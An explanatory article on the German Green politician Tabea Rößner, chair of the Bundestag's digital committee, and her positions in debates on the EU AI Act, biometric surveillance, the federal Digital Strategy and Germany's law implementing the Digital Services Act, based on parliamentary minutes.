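# Tabea Rößner on the EU AI Act and digital rights in the German Bundestag

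## Who is Tabea Rößner, and what influence did she have on AI policy?

Tabea Rößner (born 1966) is a German journalist and Green politician who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025. From December 2021 she chaired its Committee on Digital Affairs. During those years the EU negotiated and passed the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and Germany began to prepare for it. Rößner held no government office and had no vote on the Act, but she could put AI on the committee's agenda, have ministers and experts answer questions in public, and press the members of her party who sat in the government.

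### From broadcasting to the digital committee

Rößner joined the Greens in 1986 and studied musicology, art history and media studies in Cologne and Frankfurt. From 1991 to 2009 she worked as a freelance journalist for the public broadcasters Hessischer Rundfunk and ZDF and for the commercial channel RTL. She also co-chaired the Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate from 2001 to 2006. She entered the Bundestag in 2009 as a member for Mainz, the state capital, where ZDF has its headquarters.

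She spent her first eight years in the Bundestag on the committee for culture and media, where she worked on public broadcasting. After the 2017 election she moved to legal affairs and consumer protection. She therefore came to AI from media law and users' rights, with no background in computing or industrial policy, which probably explains much of her later choice of questions. She was still negotiating on culture and media in the coalition talks of autumn 2021, a few weeks before she became chair of the digital committee. She also sat on the advisory board of the Federal Network Agency, the regulator that now has central roles under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and from 2022 on the board of trustees of a German-Israeli forum for AI in health care.

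In July 2024 Rößner announced that she would not stand again. The same month Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier (2024) reported on a wish list that the Green group's digital working group had sent to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The working group wanted a new directorate-general in Brussels responsible for AI regulation, data policy, IT security and media policy. Rößner said its priorities were to keep mass surveillance ruled out, have the authorities enforce data protection consistently, and protect fundamental rights in AI. No public office or statement of hers on digital policy has turned up since she left parliament in 2025. She had been out of parliament for about a year when the digital minister, Wildberger (2026), addressed the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 about the bill to carry out the AI Act in Germany (*Rede zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*).

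### What a committee chair can and cannot do

Seats on Bundestag committees reflect the relative strength of the parliamentary groups. In December 2023 the Committee on Digital Affairs had 32 voting members, five of them Greens, and Rößner's vote counted the same as any other. When the plenary refers a bill or a report to committees, it names one as the lead. That committee writes the recommendation on which the plenary votes, and its chair signs it; the other committees only advise. The *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim minutes of 13 December 2023, lists eleven papers from other bodies on the agenda. The digital committee led on one, a report about AI and distributed ledgers in public administration, and advised on the other ten, including two laws on digital health care and health data. It did have the lead on the AI Act, as Rößner reminded the government that day. A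 committee may also take up a subject on its own initiative, and the digital committee did so with the government's reports on the Act.

The chair settles the agenda and speaking times together with one representative from each parliamentary group. The December meeting opened with a dispute over speaking times. The representatives had agreed that members without a group should get half a group's question time, at most two minutes, and only once per item. Anke Domscheit-Berg, who had just lost her group status, called the rule highly undemocratic because the groups could keep the first round short and leave her with a minute. Rößner answered that nobody had objected when the same rule applied to another member, and put it to the vote. It passed, with the AfD voting against it.

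Minutes later, Reinhard Brandl of the conservative CDU/CSU complained that new budget amendments had arrived at 1:30 that afternoon, too late for anyone to check them. Rößner agreed that this was not in order, but the amendments came from the budget committee, so she could only offer to pass the complaint on.

The minutes list Rößner under two names. As "Die Vorsitzende" (the chair), she welcomes guests, gives speakers the floor and keeps time, so her friendly remarks in that role are poor evidence of what she thought of a policy. As "Abg. Tabea Rößner", the Green member, she asks political questions. On 13 December she spoke in both roles. As a member she asked the government how it meant to supervise the AI Act in Germany, and as chair she thanked the negotiators for their stamina.

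As chair, Rößner presided over a public hearing on 15 May 2024 about the leeway that the AI Act leaves to member states, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). The European Parliament had already approved the Act, and the Council of member states followed six days later, so the experts at the hearing could affect only how Germany applied the law. KI Bundesverband (2024), the association of German AI companies, submitted a written statement. After the Act's adoption, its managing director, Daniel Abbou, warned that differing national interpretations would only hurt the industry.

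Article 43 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, also lets committees require ministers to appear, but committees cannot give them orders. On EU laws, the Bundestag may adopt an opinion that the government has to take into account in its negotiations, which is about the limit of its power. Even the government did not negotiate directly in the trilogue, the talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. When Brandl asked in December 2023 who had negotiated for Germany, Franziska Brantner, the state secretary responsible, replied that Spain had done so as holder of the Council presidency, on a mandate the member states had agreed beforehand. A committee chair in Berlin could therefore try to influence the German position, which was one of 27 that went into that mandate.

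### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and emotion recognition at work and in schools. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who gets a loan, remain legal, but providers must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Chatbot operators must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no new duties. General-purpose models do not fit this scheme, since one model can serve thousands of uses, so lawmakers gave them separate rules in two tiers. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes a systemic risk and adds duties. Brantner told the committee that, as far as her ministry had heard,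 GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded that threshold. Germany, France and Italy had contested the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eight months before Rößner became chair. The trilogue ended on 8 December 2023 with a provisional deal. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and came into force on 1 August, but its duties start in stages.

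### Who ran digital policy in the traffic-light coalition

The coalition of SPD, Greens and the liberal FDP that took office in December 2021 put digital policy and transport in one ministry under Volker Wissing of the FDP. Bitkom, the association of German digital companies, welcomed this in *Zur Digitalstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2022) as the first time digital policy had equal standing in the cabinet. It also pointed out that other ministries kept important powers, above all those for economics, the interior and research.

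The economics ministry, under the Green Robert Habeck, and the justice ministry, under the FDP's Marco Buschmann, led on the AI Act. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the public extract from the same December minutes, therefore records Brantner of the economics ministry and Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry reporting on the outcome of the trilogue. Wissing arrived only afterwards, for a different item. Brandl told him that he, as digital minister, had played no part in the discussion of the Act. Wissing thought this a particularly bad example. He said he had represented the government at the G7 and G20 and had himself proposed the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. He added that the government had spoken with one clear voice at the telecommunications ministers' meeting the week before.

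Brandl made the stronger case in this exchange, since the minister cited a voluntary code and good coordination but named nothing in the Act that his ministry had negotiated. Maik Außendorf, a Green colleague of Rößner's, took the opposite view, saying he was glad the powers were spread out. He argued that each of the officials who had appeared that day had already achieved more than the CDU/CSU's former state minister for digital affairs.

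The split was awkward for Rößner because, as chair, she was scrutinising the work of Brantner, a state secretary from her own Green party, on the AI Act. The digital minister, whose plans she could attack more freely, was not in charge of it.

The CDU/CSU had been criticising this weakness since its motion *Stillstand und unklare Zuständigkeiten in der Digitalpolitik beenden* (2022). In the debate two days later, its member Marc Biadacz counted three ministries in charge of the data strategy and five in charge of digital identities, and called for a proper digital ministry. According to the Bundestag's plenary minutes, Rößner replied from her seat, "You didn't set one up either!" She was right, as the CDU/CSU had led the government for the previous sixteen years without creating one, though it did so after the next election. That ministry, under Wildberger, now presents the German AI bill.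 It combines digital affairs with state modernisation and does not cover transport.

### The Digital Strategy and the questioning of Wissing

That debate, on 22 September 2022, was about the government's Digital Strategy, which illustrates what scrutiny from inside a coalition can achieve. The cabinet had adopted the strategy at the end of August. In the SPD-Fraktion's *Mit der Digitalstrategie steht der Fahrplan* (2022), the SPD's digital spokesman, Jens Zimmermann, said he was pleased that the government had taken up his working group's comments on the first draft. Parliament then received the Bundesregierung's *Digitalstrategie* (2022) for information only, so members could not amend it.

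Wissing (2022), in *Rede zur Digitalstrategie der Bundesregierung*, said that Germany ranked only 13th among the 27 EU states in digitalisation. Three "lever projects" were meant to make the others possible: secure digital identities, common international standards, and faster networks with more available data. Another 18 "lighthouse projects" came from individual ministries. Wissing also set targets by which voters could judge the government in 2025. People would have identity cards and driving licences on their phones, at least 80 percent of those with statutory health insurance would use an electronic patient file, and half of all connections would run on fibre. A monitoring scheme would show where progress had stalled.

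The Greens had already criticised the strategy in a press release, which Biadacz read out before revealing whose it was. They wrote that the strategy reflected the aims of the coalition agreement only to a limited extent and left open the "digital budget", money for digital projects that the coalition partners had promised each other but not yet put into the federal budget. The statement came from the group, not from Rößner herself. Her colleague Tobias Bacherle did not disown it, and said the Greens were prepared to criticise their own side while still in government.

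Rößner's other recorded interjection was friendlier. While Misbah Khan was listing what digital policy meant to the Greens (fundamental rights, sustainability, social policy, feminism), Rößner called out "And democracy!" and Khan added it.

In December, Rößner, Außendorf and colleagues (2022) complained in *Digitalisierung zum Treiber des Klimaschutzes machen* that Germany had no comprehensive way to monitor and regulate the energy use of its digital infrastructure across sectors. They argued that without one, politicians could neither measure total consumption properly nor act on it.

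In the September debate, Wissing answered the opposition by saying that if progress was too slow, it was because the previous government had left the country near the starting line. He did not mention the digital budget, which eco (2022), the internet industry association, noted still did not exist in December 2022. The following August, Bitkom (2023) found that the government had finished barely more than one in ten of the digital projects planned for its term and had not begun one in four. Both associations lobby for their members and have reasons to want more spending, but it is easy to check that the budget was missing.

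Wissing appeared before Rößner's committee on 13 December 2023 and reported progress on networks. One household in four now had fibre, 50 percent more than a year earlier, and 5G covered 89 percent of the country. Johannes Schätzl of the SPD recalled that 5G coverage had been 87 percent in the spring and was satisfied. On AI, Wissing said that he wanted to regulate applications and leave the technology alone as far as possible, and that he could not judge the trilogue deal until he had the text.

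The targets from 2022 fared less well. Außendorf asked whether the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which was responsible for measuring the strategy's effects, had any results yet. Wissing and his head of department talked about the advisory board instead and didn't mention any results. Domscheit-Berg got the most out of Wissing in her two minutes. The government had promised to rely more on open-source software, but she said it made up only 0.5 percent of the development contracts in Wissing's own ministry. He wanted to raise the share but had no figure in mind. She then raised the ministry's data centres, only one in ten of which ran entirely on green electricity. Wissing asked for the source of this figure, which was his own ministry's answer to her written question.

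That was close to the gap that Rößner and her co-authors had described a year before, but she chaired this item without bringing it up or asking any questions. Nobody raised the digital budget. After about 45 minutes the groups had to leave for their own meetings, and Rößner cancelled the second round of questions, which she called very regrettable. The committee took note of the minister's report and asked his ministry for a supplementary one by the first week of January. By then Wissing owed the committee figures on new phone masts, an answer on minimum bandwidth, and an explanation of the data centres.

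## What did she want from the EU AI Act, and what came of it?

Rößner wanted the EU to pass the AI Act with strict rules for uses of AI that can harm people's rights. She also wanted a ban on facial recognition in public spaces and flexible duties for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks and that underlie products such as ChatGPT. The December 2023 deal included most of what she wanted but fell well short on facial recognition.

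### The plenary speech of 13 October 2023

She made her case in a speech of about five minutes, printed in full in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 129. Sitzung* (2023). The trilogue was entering its last two months, and the plenary was debating a CDU/CSU motion and an AfD motion on what Germany should ask for.

Rößner began by asking the CDU/CSU what Sleeping Beauty slumber it had woken from. She said ChatGPT had been around for a long time and developers had been training foundation models for more than ten years. Both claims were exaggerated. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP, who made the same attack later that morning, dated OpenAI's first generative language model to 2018.

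Her main argument was that, to be competitive, Europe needed AI labs, investment in research, better conditions for founders, access to data and a legal framework. A framework gives companies legal certainty, and many of them were asking for one. She called demands for deregulation anachronistic, because large technology firms and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton were themselves pointing to the risks. Ronja Kemmer shouted back that her CDU/CSU group wanted "the right regulation".

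Rößner then called the Act a paradigm shift. She said lawmakers were regulating by risk for the first time, which would also cover future technologies, so they could stop chasing each new development. This was the weakest step in her argument, because later in the same speech she praised the European Parliament for adding generative AI to the Act, which would have been unnecessary if the original scheme had covered new technology so well.

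Her examples of harm were better founded. She said the CDU/CSU wanted to delete the assessment of how a system affects fundamental rights, and the AfD wanted to delete the high-risk category altogether. In response, she cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which AI wrongly marked tens of thousands of families as fraudsters and some people took their own lives. She also mentioned dubious AI analyses in personnel departments, automated dismissals in the United States, credit scores that favour men, and chatbots that reinforce suicidal tendencies. The Act treats these kinds of use as high-risk, except for the chatbots.

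She had more questions than demands about language models. Creative workers wanted to be paid when their work was used as training data, and if nobody could earn money from new content, the models would run out of fresh material. She also feared for public debate and democracy.

Towards the end she attacked the CDU/CSU for wanting to drop environmental requirements. She said a billion ChatGPT queries in one month used as much energy as a city like Oldenburg in a year. She gave no source, and the figure can hardly be right. Oldenburg has about 170,000 inhabitants. Even if each of them used only 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, a single query would have to use 170 watt-hours, enough to run a laptop for several hours. Parsa Marvi of the SPD had made the same point with a far more modest comparison, that training GPT-3 took as much electricity as 200 people use in a year.

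Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU heckled her repeatedly for being purely negative. In his own speech, he asked whether she wanted to switch off Oldenburg or ChatGPT, and proposed restarting three nuclear power stations instead. He also said that she, the chair of the digital committee, had listed nothing but risks for five minutes. "That's not true!" she called. She had in fact started with labs and founders, but the risks took up most of her speech.

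His colleague Reinhard Brandl put the economic objection better. By his figures, 73 percent of large language models came from the United States, 15 percent from China and only 12 percent from the rest of the world, including Europe. He thought the government should focus less on regulating those few perfectly and more on getting Europe to build others. When he added that his party's colleagues in the European Parliament agreed, Rößner called out that they had voted for the Act. Brandl replied that they had to make compromises.

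Barbara Benkstein of the AfD complained about overcomplicated law but wanted developers to list the copyrighted works in their training data. Her party colleague Eugen Schmidt rejected live biometric surveillance but then demanded that the state use every technical means at the border. Petra Sitte of the Left agreed with Rößner about the environment, and Rößner applauded her for it. Sitte also criticized the Act, warning that the draft would let large technology companies judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, while schools, authorities and small firms that built on their models would have heavier duties.

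Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU asked what the coalition actually wanted, which was a fair question on foundation models. Michael Theurer, the FDP state secretary from the digital ministry, had just told the chamber that some points in the CDU/CSU motion guided the government's own position, yet Rößner and Marvi had spent much of their time criticizing that motion.

### Binding duties or self-regulation for foundation models

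With binding duties, the law itself specifies what a model's developer must do, and an authority can punish developers who don't comply. Mandatory self-regulation requires developers to follow a code of conduct, but they have a large part in writing it.

The committee first held a hearing on the AI Act on 26 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. It held another, on generative AI, on 24 May 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), Rößner, as chair, opened the second hearing by describing the tension between encouraging innovation and controlling the risks. At best, she said, clear rules would produce a market for trustworthy generative AI "made in Europe". She used almost the same slogan in her October speech, so in this case her introduction as chair seems to reflect her own opinion.

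Jonas Andrulis, the head of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, told the committee that the draft sometimes read as if every computer manufacturer had to answer for the nasty letters people might type. He said his company could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with its models. He accepted that transparency mattered, but said each new requirement took people away from development.

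Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, proposed three levels of rules. All foundation models would meet a few minimum standards, such as for the quality of training data. Heavier duties would apply only to high-risk uses such as medicine or hiring. Everyone along the chain, from the developer to the professional user, would have a right to the information they needed to comply. He warned that Google and Microsoft could easily pay the fixed costs of compliance while small European firms could not, which might leave the market to those two. Andrulis had an obvious commercial interest in light rules for models, but Hacker, who had no model to sell, also wanted most of the duties to apply to uses.

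The government went further than Hacker. In the October debate, Theurer said that it wanted only self-regulation for foundation models. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in the economics ministry, also told the Bundestag that it wanted risk-based rules for applications and "only binding self-regulation" for development. In November this position became the joint paper of Germany, France and Italy. The paper grew out of a meeting of the three countries' economics ministers in Rome, and the whole German government agreed on the text before it went to the Spanish Council presidency.

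Germany's negotiating position had drawn criticism before the paper became known. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records a question on 15 November from the independent member Joana Cotar about the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had accused Germany and France of undermining the negotiations to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Anna Christmann, a Green member of the Bundestag and the economics ministry's commissioner for start-ups, came close to conceding Bengio's point when she answered that Germany wanted not only a quick agreement but also the best conditions for those who develop AI models in Europe.

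Two Greens were defending the government's line, while the European Parliament, backed by its Green members, wanted the law itself to regulate these models. Rößner leaned towards Parliament's position. When Armand Zorn of the SPD described that position in the October debate, she called out "Exactly!", though she may only have meant that he had described it correctly. She also called out in agreement several times during Brantner's speech, but not during the passage on self-regulation.

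Her clearest statement came on 8 November, shortly before the joint paper. Anna Kassautzki of the SPD chaired the meeting that day, so Rößner spoke only as a Green. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), she said her group endorsed the "very good proposals" of the Greens in the European Parliament for a risk-based approach similar to that of the Digital Services Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms. The joint paper was on the committee's agenda on 13 December, but she asked about other things and neither defended nor criticised it.

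### The vote on the Left's motion

On 8 November the committee considered a motion by the Left for a formal Bundestag opinion on the Act. The Left wanted an authority to check high-risk systems before they went on the market, and it wanted the law to treat every foundation model like a high-risk system. It also called for stronger climate rules and a complete ban on emotion recognition and on biometric identification in public spaces.

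Rößner agreed with much of this. She supported the demand for more training in companies and schools, and said the Greens had long wanted a public register of AI systems used by the administration. She argued again that rules help business, saying that only about 15 percent of companies used AI and that more would probably do so if they knew what the law required. But she rejected a blanket high-risk label for foundation models. She said the motion went too far on this central question and that the models needed a balanced and more flexible solution.

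All the other groups voted with the Greens against the Left, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) sets out their reasons. The SPD liked the passages on transparency but thought it too early to name a German authority before the Act was final. The CDU/CSU said the risk depends on the use. It cited a project in southern Germany that uses emotion recognition to help autistic children, which it said the law should not treat like emotion recognition by the police. The FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology and predicted that developers would leave Europe. The AfD feared for small companies and start-ups.

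The CDU/CSU's argument on foundation models was the most convincing because it follows from the Act's logic. Rößner's objection supported the same conclusion, but she didn't say what her flexible solution would require of a developer.

### What the trilogue decided

The trilogue negotiators agreed on the two tiers of duties that now apply. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, respect copyright and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The law sets these duties, and codes of practice help companies show that they comply.

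In the committee on 13 December, Brandl said that most of the joint paper had not made it into the result. Brantner disagreed and said it had made a very noticeable difference. She claimed that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law, only to let smaller ones comply through codes of practice. That was a generous reading, since in October she had summed up the position as "only binding self-regulation". Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry said more modestly that one part of the field was now less regulated than Parliament had wanted. The three governments won lighter duties for most models, though they lost on the principle.

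According to the Bundestag's minutes, Marvi doubted the threshold itself, saying that developers were moving towards smaller models and that the EU could have used the number of users instead. Brantner replied that user numbers might become one of several further criteria, and that the law could be updated without another trilogue. The outcome is fairly close to what Rößner had asked for in November. Like the Digital Services Act, the tiers reserve the strictest duties for the few providers that could do the most damage, and the criteria can change. Nothing in the minutes suggests that her committee brought this about.

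### Facial recognition in public spaces

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. In real-time identification, software compares everyone who walks past a camera with a list of wanted people, which can lead to an arrest on the spot. In retrospective identification, the police search recordings for a face, which can reveal who attended a demonstration weeks earlier.

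Rößner told the committee on 8 November that the Greens rightly wanted to ban applications such as facial recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition. She did not distinguish between live and retrospective use. In the same meeting, Christmann, speaking for the government, said that EU law should rule out real-time identification in public, but that the government took a more nuanced view of retrospective use because investigators needed to evaluate evidence. Tobias Bacherle, a Green colleague of Rößner's, had already moved towards the government's position in October. He said the Greens had wanted to exclude more than live scans, but he now asked for limits on retrospective ones: a judge's order, use only for serious crimes, a legal basis and separate technical systems.

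A week later Anke Domscheit-Berg, then still a member of the Left group, asked whether "retrospective" begins a minute after the recording or the next day. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry said that it begins once the recording is complete, and that a system which treated every frame as a finished recording would still count as real-time. Domscheit-Berg objected that police could film every demonstration and market square, then check the footage against their database of offenders the next morning. The officials replied that investigators would need a specific case and would be looking for a specific person, but her example meets both conditions. Zorn was uneasy too and asked twice whether a judge would have to approve, but got no clear answer that day.

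Rößner chaired this exchange and cut Domscheit-Berg off when her time ran out. The Bundestag's minutes show that Rößner used her own speaking time to criticise the CDU/CSU for leaving biometric mass surveillance out of its motion, but she did not press the government on its position.

Germany failed to get a full ban on real-time identification. Meyer-Cabri reported on 13 December that there had been no majority for one in the Council, as most member states disagreed and France wanted the technology for the Olympic Games. The compromise was a ban with a few exceptions for serious crimes. A judge has to approve, the police may identify only the person they are looking for, and they must justify whether, how and for how long they use the system. As far as he had heard, retrospective searches would also need a judge's approval. The final Act allows real-time use to find missing people and victims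 of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an immediate threat to life, and to locate suspects in a list of serious offences. Either a court or an independent administrative authority may give the approval.

The Act doesn't oblige any country to use these exceptions, and national law can be stricter. On 13 December, Domscheit-Berg and Zorn both asked whether Germany would use this freedom, and both heard that it was too early to say. Meyer-Cabri pointed out that criminal procedure is federal law while police law is state law, so a complete German ban would probably have needed action at both levels. The coalition's security package of October 2024 went in the other direction, as it concerned powers for the police to match faces against images from the internet, a form of retrospective identification.

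### The London summit

The committee's debate on 15 November was mainly about the AI Safety Summit that the British government had hosted two weeks earlier. Ministers from 28 countries had met there to discuss especially serious risks from the most capable AI systems, and had set up an expert panel led by Bengio. The German ministries said they had pushed for more attention to AI's opportunities.

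Rößner asked how the government meant to link the many international forums now dealing with AI, from the G7 to the United Nations. She also asked about open-source models, whose code or weights anyone can use, because she had read an open letter from participants and feared that safety rules would favour closed commercial systems. An official replied that Habeck had raised open source in London, saying that openness has advantages but can also help attackers. Rößner did not raise catastrophic risk in her questions.

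Other members' questions were closer to the summit's subject. Marvi asked about working with China on AI safety and about the criticism that the summit declaration dealt with distant risks and neglected present ones. Benkstein asked whether Germany planned a safety institute like those announced in Britain and the United States, and the digital ministry said no. Rößner mentioned Hinton in October, so she knew of the wider warnings, but every example she gave in that speech was of a harm that had already happened or was under way.

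### "Worst of both worlds"

When the committee discussed the trilogue deal on 13 December, Jarzombek spoke shortly before Rößner and called the deal the "worst of both worlds". He said it would create an infrastructure for biometric identification and burden foundation models with bureaucracy. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP was pleased to hear such a clear statement against biometric surveillance from the CDU/CSU, which he thought was the party group's first.

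Rößner said her group saw the deal differently and thought it right that the trilogue had reached a conclusion, because this created rules and, above all, legal certainty. She used the rest of her time to ask about supervision and technical standards. She didn't respond to Jarzombek's point about biometric identification, although the deal allowed exceptions and so fell short of the ban she had called for five weeks earlier. Bacherle raised the point in the second round and found it worrying that anyone had needed to discuss such surveillance at all.

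Legal certainty was a reasonable hope after two and a half years of changing drafts, and companies such as Aleph Alpha had complained about the lack of it. That day it was still only a promise, and nobody in the room had the complete text, as Rößner acknowledged. When members asked whether developers would have to hand over trade secrets, or whether Germany would keep a public register of all the state's AI systems, the ministries answered that they would have to read the text first.

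## How did she want Germany to enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act?

Rößner wanted Germany to decide quickly who would supervise the AI Act and to avoid the delays it was having with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. No statement has been found in which she names the authority she wanted in charge of AI. Her position on the DSA is clearer because she helped take the German law implementing it through parliament.

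### Her questions of 13 December 2023

Under the AI Act, the AI Office, a new department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Member states' market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, supervise most other systems. When Rößner questioned the ministries about the trilogue deal, she pointed out that Germany had 200 authorities dealing with product safety, spread across a federal system. She said the country had just been through a very difficult time with the DSA and needed a good structure soon, and she asked how the government planned to set one up.

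Franziska Brantner of the economics ministry answered that she did not yet have the passages on governance. According to the Bundestag's minutes, she said the ministries would talk to possible authorities once they had the text and the law had passed. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry added only that keeping bureaucracy low would be very important. Armand Zorn of the SPD later asked which authority would take the lead and urged the government to speed up. Brantner agreed about the need for speed but said nobody had decided which authority would lead. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU had already asked whether Germany would go beyond the EU minimum. Rößner, as chair, reminded the officials of his question, and Meyer-Cabri replied with some remarks on copyright.

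The officials had some excuse because the deal was five days old, but they didn't need the final text to know that Germany had too many product safety bodies for a company to navigate.

Rößner also asked about technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and standards specify how to test this. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official European standard, so the people who write the standards decide much of what the law requires in practice. Rößner asked who had the final say, whether it was the Commission together with the Council and the European Parliament, and how long the process would take. Brantner explained that standards organisations work by consensus among companies, consumers and other groups from different countries, but she didn't say who approves the result or give a date.

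Five months later, at the committee's hearing on the Act, Robert Kilian said the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had to finish by the summer of 2025, or the autumn at the latest, to give companies enough time to prepare. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the association of German AI companies. He also wanted more German firms to take part, because the standards committees had excellent specialists but did not properly represent every type of company. Lajla Fetic, an AI governance expert, said civil society was not properly represented either.

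### The Digital Services Act and its German law

Germany had not yet passed the law it needed to apply the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA came into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Platforms must let users report illegal content and must respond to those reports. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they pose, for instance to children or elections, and the European Commission supervises how they do this. Each member state appoints a digital services coordinator, which takes complaints from users and oversees the smaller services based there.

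The German law, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz (DDG), puts this coordinator inside the Federal Network Agency, as the government's bill had proposed. The federal agency for protecting children and young people in the media, the state media regulators and the federal data protection commissioner keep part of the work. Fines can reach six percent of a platform's annual turnover. According to the Bundestag's (2024) summary of the final debate, Volker Wissing said the law was aimed at more than 5,000 small providers in Germany. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP gave the recipe site chefkoch.de as an example.

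The Bundesrat, which represents the states, wanted the states' data protection authorities to take over the federal commissioner's role. It argued that the state authorities already supervise private companies and that a federal authority would split complaints between two regulators. The government refused. The states were right that their authorities already had this power, but their proposal would have scattered platform supervision even further, the problem Rößner had complained about in December.

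### Independence and staff

Rößner chaired the hearing on the bill on 21 February 2024 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung*, 2024), four days after the DSA began to apply in full. One point of dispute was whether the coordinator could be independent. The DSA requires it to act "completely independently". The Universität Mannheim explained in a written statement that no ministry may therefore supervise the coordinator's decisions or staff. It added that this is in tension with democracy, because voters should be able to trace officials' decisions back to an election.

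The Federal Network Agency answers to the economics ministry, and the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog DDG*, the list of questions sent to the experts, asked whether the agency could act independently. The question was especially awkward for the Greens because Habeck ran the ministry and the agency's president, Klaus Müller, had been a Green minister in Schleswig-Holstein.

The coalition groups tightened the bill in committee. Rößner was one of the five rapporteurs, the members who handle a bill for their groups, but the Bundestag paper listing the changes doesn't show which came from her. The head of the coordinator's office must now know the business models of digital services and the law on them, and the government must advertise the post publicly. The agency's president proposes a candidate without taking instructions. The head may not own or run a digital company, sit on its board, or belong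 to a government or parliament. These rules protect the office fairly well against industry and party politics, although it remains part of the agency.

The groups also strengthened the coordinator's 16-member advisory board. The board can demand information from the authorities, must publish its opinions, and no longer needs a ministry's approval for its rules of procedure. Users get a complaints system that must be easy to find and use.

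In the plenary on 21 March, Rößner called it a good day for democracy. She said many people were withdrawing from online debate because it had become so poisonous. Platforms would now have to reveal how their algorithms work, provide ways to report content and moderate it better. She said a law against digital violence, meaning online threats and abuse, had to follow. In a resolution passed alongside the DDG, the coalition asked the government to consider, as part of that law, how people could avoid publishing their home address on their websites. Journalists and vulnerable groups had criticised the German legal requirement to publish contact details there.

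The opposition said more about staffing. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU said that 15 people at the Federal Network Agency would not make the internet safe. He also said that the Federal Criminal Police Office was dealing with 6,000 cases and expected 720,000, and that it had asked to grow from 44 posts to 450 but was getting no new ones. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left said the Federal Network Agency had a fifth of the posts it needed and only 300,000 euros for research. She also said she could not understand why the coalition was so late.

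The Bundestag's summary of Rößner's speech contains nothing about staff or money. Her group shared responsibility for the budget, so she had a political reason to avoid the subject. The omission still weakened her case, because platforms have less reason to fear a regulator that lacks the staff to investigate them.

Rößner responded to Beatrix von Storch of the AfD, who said the law made internet censorship possible across the EU and led towards a "digital police state". Rößner accused the AfD of talking about censorship even though it knew better. The DSA doesn't change what people may legally say, and its large fines are for platforms that neglect their duties. However, national authorities can order a platform to remove particular illegal posts, so it is very important that nobody in government can steer those authorities. Von Storch had a better argument when she questioned the coordinator's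 political independence.

The DDG passed with the coalition's votes. The CDU/CSU and the AfD voted against it, and the Left abstained. The majority rejected a CDU/CSU proposal for a different supervisory structure.

### The hearing on the AI Act, 15 May 2024

Two months later the committee held a hearing on the same problem for AI. In her opening remarks as chair, Rößner said Germany should give companies legal certainty with little bureaucracy and needed powerful supervision that fitted in with the authorities for other digital laws. Kilian Groß of the European Commission explained that the Act applies directly and that countries may not add requirements for putting an AI product on the market. He said they can still restrict certain uses, especially at work and in biometric identification, and choose their own supervisors.

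Almost all the experts who spoke about supervision wanted companies and users to have one place to turn to. Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations didn't want people to be sent back and forth between authorities. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association asked what would happen if one authority checked data protection, another assessed risk, and they disagreed.

The experts divided over which authority should be in charge:

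- Kilian recommended an existing federal authority such as the Federal Network Agency, with a task force to make sure that state and specialist authorities read the law the same way. Founders had told him that data protection authorities were much stricter in Berlin and Hamburg than in Munich, and he didn't want this to happen with AI.
- Fetic thought that either the Federal Network Agency or the data protection authorities could do the job. The first would have to hire people who understood fundamental rights, and the second would have to learn how to test products. A completely new authority would take too long.
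- Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, doubted that any single authority could cover everything from farming to mechanical engineering. He wanted the specialist authorities to learn about AI, and he did not want data protection or consumer advocates in charge, as he feared for competitiveness.
- David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, saw hardly any alternative to a federal authority and would have kept the states out of market surveillance as far as possible.

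Roth-Isigkeit also raised a constitutional problem. According to the Bundestag's minutes, he said Germany could give the task either to a federal authority or to the states. He said the constitution did not allow a mixed administration in which a federal centre of expertise worked with the states' specialist authorities.

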